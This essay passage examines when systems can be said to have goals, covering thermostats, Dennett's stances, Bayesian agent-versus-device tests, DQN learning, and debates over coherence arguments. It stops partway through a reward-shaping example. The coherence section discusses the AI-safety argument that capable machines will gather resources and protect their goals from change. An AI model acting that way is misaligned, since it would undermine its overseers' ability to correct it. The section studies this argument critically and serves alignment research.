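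The long list also mixes the purposes of an action with its side effects. If Thoma makes coffee instead of tea, she leaves the house five minutes later. The outcome has to include this delay, since on some days it would change her choice. But on an ordinary morning she doesn't make coffee in order to leave later, just as Anscombe's man doesn't work the pump in order to make it click.

To find her reasons, we have to look at many of these preferences together and ask which features keep making a difference. If she switches to tea before every important meeting, she probably wants to stay calm. Thoma argues against the mentalists that this inference works just as well if the preferences only summarise her choices. The mentalist version also covers fewer people. On a morning with no meeting, she may be half awake and think only of coffee. She has a reason for making it, and would have made tea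 if there had been a meeting, but she has never formed an attitude to the full list of circumstances.

### How mentalists can reply

A mentalist can say that real preferences are a safer guide to someone's desires than choices are. Thoma answers that the two differ only when people choose against their preferences, and in those cases the preferences don't explain the choice anyway. That is true of the choice in question, but the preferences can still help us predict other choices. Suppose someone drinks tea for a month on medical advice, then makes it once more out of habit although she would rather have coffee. Going only by her choices, we might conclude that she was losing her taste for coffee and wrongly predict that she will choose tea next week. Knowing her preference would prevent this mistake, but we would still have to discover it, and Thoma cites evidence that people typically construct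 detailed preferences on the spot when asked for them.

Mentalists can also argue that nobody could respond so reliably to meetings, milk and lateness without weighing them, and that a detailed preference is the result of this weighing. Thoma allows that people may weigh such features, perhaps unconsciously, but says the weighing can lead straight to a choice. In one psychological model she cites, people consider one feature of an option at a time, keep a running total, and act when the total passes a threshold, possibly before they have considered every feature. She argues that adding a preference between the weighing and the choice explains nothing more.

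Whether that is right depends on what else the result of the weighing affects. Suppose she decides on tea the night before. She may put out the teapot, tell her flatmate not to grind any coffee, and be annoyed in the morning to find there is no tea. A lasting state of mind would explain all of this, so the mentalist's extra preference adds something to the explanation here. It adds much less when she makes coffee half asleep.

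But even if she did form an overall preference for tea the night before, we couldn't infer from it that she was worried about her nerves. Her flatmate included the caffeine and the meeting in his model because he knew her well enough to suspect that already. Thoma acknowledges that people who build such models probably begin by thinking about what the chooser might want.

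## A thermostat: when it is right to ascribe a goal

Thoma's flatmate could begin by guessing what she wanted because people plainly do want things. It is less clear that we may guess what a machine wants. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that we sometimes may. He illustrated this with a thermostat, which is simple enough to understand without ascribing wants to it.

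McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. Like the torpedo, it works by negative feedback. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

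### When the ascription is legitimate

McCarthy argued that ascribing a belief or want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He admitted that engineers can understand a thermostat well without ascribing beliefs or wants to it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But the same three beliefs and one goal fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

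When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help a repairer see that the wires need checking and the sensor doesn't.

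His conditions apply to a whole set of beliefs and goals at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly in response to what the machine detects. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and this should explain as much of its behaviour as possible. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which means ascribing none to a stone.

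McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs and goals to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that its behaviour is like a very short message, and more than one solution fits. McCarthy offered a second, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he wasn't sure which was better. We could add a third, in which the goal is a certain reading on the sensor, whatever the temperature of the room. He didn't expect this ambiguity with more complicated systems, because otherwise we would often find it with people we know.

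### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour using the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Most of us can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, we would have to return to the physical stance.

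When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. We can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it can see that it would lose a rook by doing so, without knowing anything about its circuits.

Many people would accept the intentional stance as a useful method of prediction, but Dennett also claimed that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable from that stance. One objection is that this would give beliefs and desires to everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its belief and desire to fit, so the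 intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we lacked.

An engineer who understands thermostats gains no predictive power from the intentional stance. A thermostat would then seem to want a warm room from the householder's point of view but not from the engineer's. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a version of this objection that applies to people. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. To them, we are as simple as thermostats. If having a purpose depends on who is watching, they could truly say that we have none.

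Dennett replied that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. In his example, Martians might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they would be missing a real pattern.

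Dennett (1991) later proposed, in *Real Patterns*, that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. He considered pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, saying so is much shorter, even if we also have to list a few exceptions.

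The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. That rule is the grid's entire physics, and it predicts every cell perfectly. In principle, somebody could build a chess computer out of trillions of these cells. To find the computer's next move from the rule, we would have to follow the cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas somebody who treated it as a chess player could look for White's best move.

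This is a good reply to Nozick, because the shorter description exists whether or not the Martians need it. But which beliefs and desires to ascribe can still depend partly on the observer. Dennett accepted that two people could ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman, predict her about equally well for years, and still disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster tonight. Each would attribute their own wrong predictions to noise. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right, and that the choice between their descriptions could depend on whether an observer preferred simplicity or fewer errors.

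Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, under which a pattern is really there only if a short program can interpret the system's physical states as that pattern. This should rule out contrived readings of a rock as a chess player, but a thermostat passes easily, since "the switch is closed" translates as "it believes the room is too cold".

A pattern can be real without being a purpose, though. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches on at 19 and off at 21" are both much shorter than a year's record of the heating going on and off, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard.

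Dennett called the thermostat a degenerate case. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to warmth. We could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs it could do, until we couldn't imagine it doing anything but heating this house.

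The philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks for something similar in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal that wants food looks for it in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. These cases have the want in common, but no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a mechanical explanation covers exactly the same cases as the supposed want. This wouldn't be true of the thermostat that buys fuel.

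### Calculating whether something is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to what it detects, and an agent by the goal it pursues. We can describe anything either way, so they compare how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour.

The observer starts with a set of possible devices. Each is a rule that assigns a probability to every action, based on what the system has detected and done so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions the system took gives the probability of the whole record under that rule. The observer then averages these probabilities over all the devices, giving more weight to devices that were more plausible beforehand. We can call this average D.

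For agents, the observer starts with a set of possible goals and works out the best actions for each. The observer assumes that an agent usually takes a best action but makes a mistake with some probability, so a record with many good moves towards a goal is probable under that goal. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward, and inverse reinforcement learning works back from the actions to a reward that would explain them. Averaging the record's probability over all the goals and error rates gives a second probability, A.

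If the observer thought beforehand that the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is an agent as A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device that could respond only to what was in the cell in front of it and to its own last move, or as an agent with the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

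In one test, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of this movement was about one in 77 million if the triangle was a device and one in 82,000 if it was an agent (negative natural logarithms of 18.16 and 11.31). The movement was therefore about 944 times as probable for an agent as for a device. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the triangle was 99.9% likely to be an agent.

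Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach at all. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because the rule "if there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its moves very well without assuming that it wanted to avoid walls. Because the calculation allows only these two classifications, a triangle that moved at random was rated 92% likely to be a device, even though neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

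### How the prior changes the answer

Suppose we had thought beforehand that devices were a thousand times as common as agents. The odds that the triangle which went to the magenta balloon was an agent would then be 944 to 1,000, a probability of 49% instead of 99.9%.

Whether the evidence favours an agent or a device also depends on which goals the observer considers. Imagine that a triangle moves right ten times in a row, each time after a move to the right and with an empty cell ahead. Moving right is the only best move for reaching the red balloon and is always wrong for the other three. By the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the probability of these moves is about 1 in 44 if the triangle is an agent and 1 in 286 if it is a device, which favours an agent by 6.5 to 1. If the observer had considered a hundred goals, and moving right was wrong for 99 of them, the red balloon would have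 had a lower prior weight. The probability for an agent would then be about 1 in 1,100, which favours a device by nearly 4 to 1.

In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, a triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then change its mind and go to another. A device explains this better than an agent by about a trillion to one if the observer considers only agents that never change their goal, but an agent is the better explanation by about 700 trillion to one if agents may occasionally switch goals.

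Computing time causes a similar problem. If only the length of a description counts, we can describe any agent as a device by adding a standard planning program to its goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. If we also count computing time against devices but ignore the time agents spend planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with an extra penalty for complicated goals.

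They acknowledge this and call the result a subjective probability. More evidence can overcome some priors. For example, a few more direct trips to the magenta balloon from different starting points would probably outweigh a prior of a thousand to one. But no amount of evidence will let the observer infer a goal that the observer never considered.

Whether we should describe a thermostat as a device or an agent depends almost entirely on the prior, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes an agent. Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. To describe it as a device, we would need a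 huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it maximises that function.

### Simple goals that explain a lot of competence

The contrast between the thermostat and the Go network is central to a definition by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, whose *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out a mathematical theory of agents. To score a policy, we propose a utility function and beliefs about the environment. We then take the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the policy by that utility function, given those beliefs, and subtract the length of the shortest description of the utility function and beliefs. The policy's score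 is the highest result we can get from any choice of utility function and beliefs.

If the goal and beliefs take 500 bits to write down, and no program shorter than 10,500 bits would achieve the goal as well as the policy does, the score is at least 10,000. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. A thermostat scores about zero because its rule takes no more bits to write down than its goal. A clumsy policy also scores low because a short program could match its performance. A utility function that simply rewards whatever the policy does would not raise the score, because it would be about as long as the policy.

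But a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some very agentic programs may score low, because explicit methods of finding the best action can be simple. A short program could play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation, though it would take longer than the universe has existed. If the measure considers only program length, AlphaGo gets a low score for having the goal of winning, because a short program plays at least as well. The measure would have to take computing time into account too.

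Kosoy also hopes that we can work out the utility function of a highly agentic policy from its behaviour, at least approximately, although a rock has no natural utility function. The conjecture that made this precise turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true. Any such inference has to rely heavily on the policy's competence, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity alone doesn't single out a goal.

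### Goals that come from learning

All these proposals start from what a system does or would do. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does.

Butlin begins with Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must have learned its behaviour. A bird that tries red pellets and likes them will learn to peck when its visual system is in the state that red pellets produce. It learns this partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer built in that connection. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when design and evolution don't. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying,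 and accepts the learning requirement without fully defending it.

He thinks the theory still counts too many things as agents, including AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state correlated with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning. After each picture, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. The answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward but isn't told which action would have been best, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

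Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. It keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(current) is the estimate for the action it took, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action now available, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

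Suppose picking up a coin ends a game with 1 point, while picking up a key earns nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and, for simplicity, each update corrects the whole error. The first time the system opens the door, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the formula gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the key rises to 9. The system will now choose the key over the coin because the key lets it open the door.

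For Butlin, a system has a goal if its learning is sensitive to consequences in this way. He compares this learning to natural selection. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that doesn't pump has failed. Similarly, DQN's history sets a standard by which its actions succeed or fail. Unlike a heart, which has only a function, DQN as a whole has a goal, because it learned to choose actions for what they contribute to later reward. If Butlin is right, there is a fact about the system's goal whether or not anyone adopts a stance towards it.

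Butlin says that a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves has no goal, even if it would do the same as DQN in every situation. The copy picks up the key because that was the correct answer in its training data, and the key's usefulness matters only because it helped to produce that data. The theory also implies that a robot that plans its route through a maze has no goal if engineers supplied the map and the planning method and the robot learned nothing. This is harder to accept, since the robot chooses each turn because of where it leads.

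Language models trained only to predict the next word also lack goals on this view, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they see next. Developers now usually train them further by reinforcement learning, often on tasks with many steps, and models trained this way meet Butlin's conditions much more easily.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet Butlin's conditions for having a goal, but a more advanced one could. Suppose that two thermostats turn the heating on at five so that the house is warm by seven. An engineer programmed the first to do this. The second learned to do it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a warm house at seven and a small penalty for using fuel. On Butlin's view, only the second has a goal, while on Dennett's, the two are alike as long as they behave alike. Their behaviour will differ if the second is still learning when the owner insulates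 the loft, because it will learn to start later while the first keeps wasting fuel. But if the manufacturer has switched the learning off, both will waste the same amount of fuel, and Butlin would still say that only the second has a goal. The second thermostat's learning history would explain why it starts at five, but it wouldn't help the owner predict what either thermostat will do next.

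## A robot that only twitches: utility functions that fit any behaviour

We had to examine a particular thermostat to say whether it had a goal. Some AI safety researchers have tried to settle the question for all very capable machines at once, with coherence arguments. They argue that a machine with inconsistent preferences would keep losing things it wants. A very capable machine wouldn't let this happen, they say, so it must maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals.

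An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades it willingly makes. Suppose an agent would pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. If it starts with an apple, a trader can give it a cherry, then a banana, then the apple again, charging a cent for each swap. The agent ends up with the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can start again. Like Maurice's preferences about holidays, these are circular, so no utilities for the three fruits fit them.

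Keeping the apple would have been better in every way. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one situation. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow dominated strategies. We can't expect to catch a machine much cleverer than us following one, since it could notice the mistake too. So it will look to us as if it maximises expected utility, and people who accept the argument expect it to gather resources and protect its goals from change.

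Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a robot that only twitches would look like an expected utility maximiser. But Shah argued that we can't infer from this whether the robot has goals, because any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility.

### Shah's construction

For any policy, Shah defines a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything the agent has observed and done so far and a is an action. The function equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less.

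Suppose a robot runs for two steps and at each step can only twitch its left arm or its right. Its wiring makes it twitch its left arm first, and then whichever arm it did not just twitch.

| History | Robot's action | Utility of twitching left | Utility of twitching right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 |

Left then right scores 1 + 1 = 2, left then left and right then left each score 1, and right then right scores 0. The robot twitches left then right, so it maximises this function. If we rewired it to twitch differently, we would only have to move the 1s to match its new behaviour, and it would maximise the new function too.

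A commenter on Shah's post found a gap in the construction. Suppose twitching right at the start would knock the robot's charging cable into place, so that it ran for ten steps instead of two. It could then give up the first point and collect nine more, and the function would give a higher total to something the robot doesn't do. To prevent this, we can give the robot 0 at every step after it first departs from its policy. Shah had assumed that the robot runs forever, in which case either version works.

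If Shah's robot breaks down, it just stops, and the utility function that fits its behaviour gives the highest score to breaking down at exactly that moment. A clever robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might instead guard its power supply, since it can't twitch without electricity. Shah's other examples include an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can cheat Shah's agents out of anything, because they aren't trying to keep anything.

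Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its arms. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but in that case we expect machines to have goals because of what we know about the people who build them. Shah also expects most machines with an explicitly stored utility function to have goals, because a function that engineers can write down has to be fairly simple.

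This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If nothing is uncertain and every outcome is a complete history, their axioms require only that preferences be transitive. We can satisfy that by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it rejected. The theorem is more useful to someone who already has preferences among outcomes but doesn't know which outcome an action will bring.

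### States and histories

A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, while a history includes everything that led up to it. The fruit trade looks foolish if the agent's utility depends only on states and it prefers an apple and a dollar to an apple and 97 cents. If its utility depends on histories, it may like going round the circle of trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the more familiar example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, as if she had been money-pumped, but she spent it because she wanted a week in Paris.

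Utility functions over histories can fit any behaviour. This is the most extreme form of Broome's dilemma about how finely to describe outcomes, because every choice adds to the agent's history, so the agent never faces the same options twice.

A utility function over states can be too narrow. If only the final state counts, and we ignore souvenirs and memories, a week in Paris counts only as money spent. Adding up the utilities of the states along the way would make the days in Paris count. But giving a neighbour £20 may lead to the same state whether or not she lent you £20 last week, and then the function can't value repaying a debt differently from giving a gift.

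We could put the loan into the snapshot by including a written record of it. But if a state can include a complete record of the agent's actions, a utility function over states can fit any behaviour too. For this reason, another commenter on Shah's post suggested considering only states that contain no record of what the agent did.

With that restriction, observed choices can conflict. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), considers a world without chance and an agent with values over the state at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach either its charging dock or a window from each of two rooms. If it goes to the dock from one room and the window from the other, it can't strictly prefer either final position. It could still be indifferent between them, and a function that gives every final state the same utility fits any behaviour.

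*Coherence of caches and agents* likewise looks for coherence in agents that maximise utility over distant outcomes, such as those far in the future. Many choices can affect the same distant outcome, so we can check whether they are consistent with one another. We could not do this if each choice had its own immediate outcome and the agent cared only about those outcomes.

Restricting utility functions to states gives the claim more content, but we then need a reason to think that an advanced machine cares about states. People often care about how things happen. The paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over histories and adds an axiom about those preferences.

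### Preferences with gaps

Even if we describe outcomes coarsely, an agent may avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves what coherence arguments need, which is that an agent without a utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not prove this. According to Thornley, neither does Savage's, nor any of the others that people usually cite.

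Money pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap. Thornley's objection concerns the completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. An agent choosing between a concert and a day at the seaside might prefer a good seat at the concert (A) to a bad seat (A−), but have no preference between either seat and the seaside (B). The agent isn't indifferent between A and B, because if it were, and it preferred A to A−, it would have to prefer B to A−.

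The agent has a ticket for A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the agent has no reason to refuse. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and the agent again has no reason to refuse, so it ends up exchanging a good seat for a bad one.

Thornley answers that an agent can refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this policy gives up A for B, but then refuses A− because it could have had A. It never acts against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. The trader can't exploit it, yet no utility function over the three outings represents its preferences.

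A critic who wrote a book on money pumps replied that this agent violates decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. When the agent holds B and the trader offers A−, the agent can no longer get the good seat, and nothing it can still get is better than A−, so it has no reason to rule A− out. The critic added that the agent could also avoid the pump by completing its preferences, so avoiding the pump can't by itself justify Thornley's policy.

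This reply has some force as an argument about rationality. But Thornley is arguing about what advanced machines will do, so he is willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse A−. A machine that remembers what it turned down may still follow the policy, and no theorem rules this out.

Other commenters asked for a realistic example of a capable, useful system with incomplete preferences. One example is a firm with two partners who can each veto any change. Suppose the first partner ranks the outings A, A−, B and the second ranks them B, A, A−. The firm prefers A to A− but has no settled preference between A and B. If it starts with A, the first partner vetoes every proposed swap, so the firm loses nothing. Ranking everything also takes time and computing power, which may outweigh the loss from an occasional bad trade, especially if nobody is around to exploit the gaps in its preferences.

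Shah's construction does give Thornley's agent a utility function, though, if we describe outcomes by complete histories. So the claim that an unexploitable agent must maximise expected utility is trivial if it is about histories, but Thornley's agent is a counterexample if the claim is about outings or fruit.

### How simple is the function?

In a reply to Shah posted in December 2019, Ronny Fernandez accepted that a utility function fits the twitching robot but argued that we would be foolish to use it. To predict the robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the ones the function scores as 1. The second program would be longer and predict nothing more. We also couldn't write out its utility function without first knowing how the robot twitches.

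Fernandez therefore proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility, and that it seems goal-directed to us if we predict it best that way. Dennett and Kosoy use similar ideas, but Fernandez's proposal responds directly to Shah's example.

Shah objected that some people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues a goal, yet they needn't fear it will take over the world. This counts against defining goals by which model a particular person finds easiest, but not against defining them by the shortest program, whose length depends only on the choice of programming language. Fernandez also never claimed that everything with a goal is dangerous, and wanted a definition that would include mice.

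Simplicity does exclude most of the policies that Shah's construction covers. Our robot needed a table with three rows for two steps, and for n steps it would need 2ⁿ − 1 rows. For 300 steps that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could store such a table, so any policy that a real machine follows must have a shorter description. But that description can be as short as "always twitch left" and not mention a goal.

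If Fernandez is right, coherence arguments need a stronger premise than that some utility function fits an advanced machine, since one fits the twitching robot too. Fernandez still expects that the best way to predict most systems more intelligent than us will be to treat them as maximisers, but left the case for this to another post.

### A pressure towards goals

Kosoy, reviewing Shah's post, agreed with its main argument but thought Shah had attacked the wrong claim. Shah's main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing made coherence arguments well known. As Kosoy reads him, Yudkowsky meant only that if an agent has goals, it must maximise expected utility. On this reading, the theorems specify how an agent with goals should choose, but they can't show that a given machine has goals.

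Shah agrees that the theorems can do this, and replies that many readers took them to support the stronger claim. Kosoy also concedes that knowing that agents with goals maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much" unless we restrict the utility functions.

Grace thinks Shah understates what coherence arguments show by considering only what they logically imply. Even if they rule out no behaviour, they might make some kinds much more likely, because an agent can look consistent from the outside while its preferences conflict.

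In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may just enjoy agreeing to things, in which case it has done well. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it.

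Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

She also thinks such reforms will usually lead towards goals. For example, a creature that sometimes gives 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes sells a red one for 10 blue ones loses 5 blue balls each time it does both. The obvious repair is to settle on a single price, perhaps 12, so that it wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted. Hardly any repair process would instead make it want one exact sequence of trades.

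Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure may not apply to something that has no preferences, and it affects an agent with preferences only if the agent can notice a conflict, care about it and act on it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise finds some pressure only where a system already has at least minimal goals.

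Shah and Grace exchanged comments and turned out to disagree about very little. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. But Shah objected to the earlier step of inferring that a machine cares about something because it is intelligent, and questioned whether even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

The pressure may also stop well short of a single utility function. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), DragonGod points out that people and animals have values that depend on context, such as fear and friendship, and don't behave as if they were maximising one fixed quantity. A commenter on that post added that agents may resolve the conflicts they notice without wanting to become maximisers, because that would change them in ways their present values oppose. The fruit buyer could also make a simpler repair,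 keeping its circular preferences but refusing to trade more than twice a day.

### What would it mean for a real system to maximise utility?

Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, thought both sides were missing a definition. If maximising expected utility is a matter of behaviour, Shah has shown that everything does it. Grace says it also depends on the agent's inner preferences, but doesn't define them in the main text. In a footnote, she suggests that something inside an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in many circumstances. That defines preferences by behaviour again, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies.

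Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points inside them.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if theorems showed that doctors could best decide whom to treat first by giving each patient a number of health points. Ngo agreed that health points might help doctors set priorities, but not that they would help anyone build an artificial liver, because they don't describe cells or tissues. Similarly, a utility function may be a useful summary of an agent's choices without helping people design its goals.

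Grace's examples work because we can imagine the agents' motives. We know that people in cars have wishes, and she tells us what moves the gym assistant. In practice, we would have to find out. We could tell the assistant that the user is paying a dollar more for less. If it cancels the upgrade, its earlier choices were probably a mistake by its own standards. An assistant that just enjoys agreeing to things might instead thank us and accept the next offer. This test can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same three purchases, though it doesn't supply Ngo's definition.

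### Training that grades results

Years after Shah's post appeared, a commenter wrote that it had missed the point. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning scores an agent on the results of its actions, so almost any such training will give a strategy that runs in circles lower scores and remove it. Evolution has done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but the commenter thought training would eliminate that preference.

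Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that still has to be given. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will do alarming things to secure them. Shah had said only that the second part is not enough by itself. Training that grades results is a good reason to believe the first part, and this commenter strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that expectation is based on how people train machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about consistency.

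Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists three reasons for expecting machines of this kind. The first is that machines that pursue results ruthlessly may outcompete the rest. The second is that, inside one machine, the parts that pursue results may suppress the parts that don't. The third is training. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in all three. Shah also came to think that powerful systems were more likely to have goals, as it began to seem more plausible that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would produce them.

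What training removes depends on what we grade. Suppose we grade the fruit buyer in training on how much money it has left after nine trades. A policy that goes round the circle three times ends up nine cents down, and training will soon eliminate it. Twitching between trades loses no money, so it doesn't lower the grade and training may leave it in place. A good grade also doesn't prove that the buyer cares about money. It may have learned only to refuse any trade that carries a fee, in which case it would turn down a one-cent fee even for an apple it could sell for a dollar.

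## A robot in a corridor: inferring one reward from behaviour

Even if we know that a machine has a goal, perhaps because its makers trained it on results, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour which goal it has. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a "dualism" between an agent's goals and its actions, in which the goals determine the actions in a given environment, apart from ties, and we can infer the goals from the actions. They add that people's goals compete and change, so human behaviour may fit no utility function. But the inference can fail even for a robot that pursues one fixed goal perfectly.

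### Three rewards for the same behaviour

A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with its charging dock in the right-hand one. At each step it moves one cell left or right. If it tries to go left from the left-hand cell, it hits the wall and stays put. A run ends when the robot reaches the dock. We watch what it does in each of the other two cells, and it always goes right.

A reward function gives each step a score. The robot maximises its total score, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Here are three reward functions it might have:

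| Step | Dock reward | Shaped reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to middle | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Middle to dock | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Middle to left | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Left into the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the dock reward, going right from the middle earns 1, while going left and coming back earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. From the left-hand cell, going straight to the dock earns 0.9, and hitting the wall first earns 0.81. So the robot should always go right.

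Potential-based shaping turns the first column into the second. We give each cell a number, called its potential, which must be 0 where the run ends. For each step, we add to the reward 0.9 times the potential of the cell the robot enters and subtract the potential of the cell it leaves. Here the middle cell has potential 5 and the others have potential 0.

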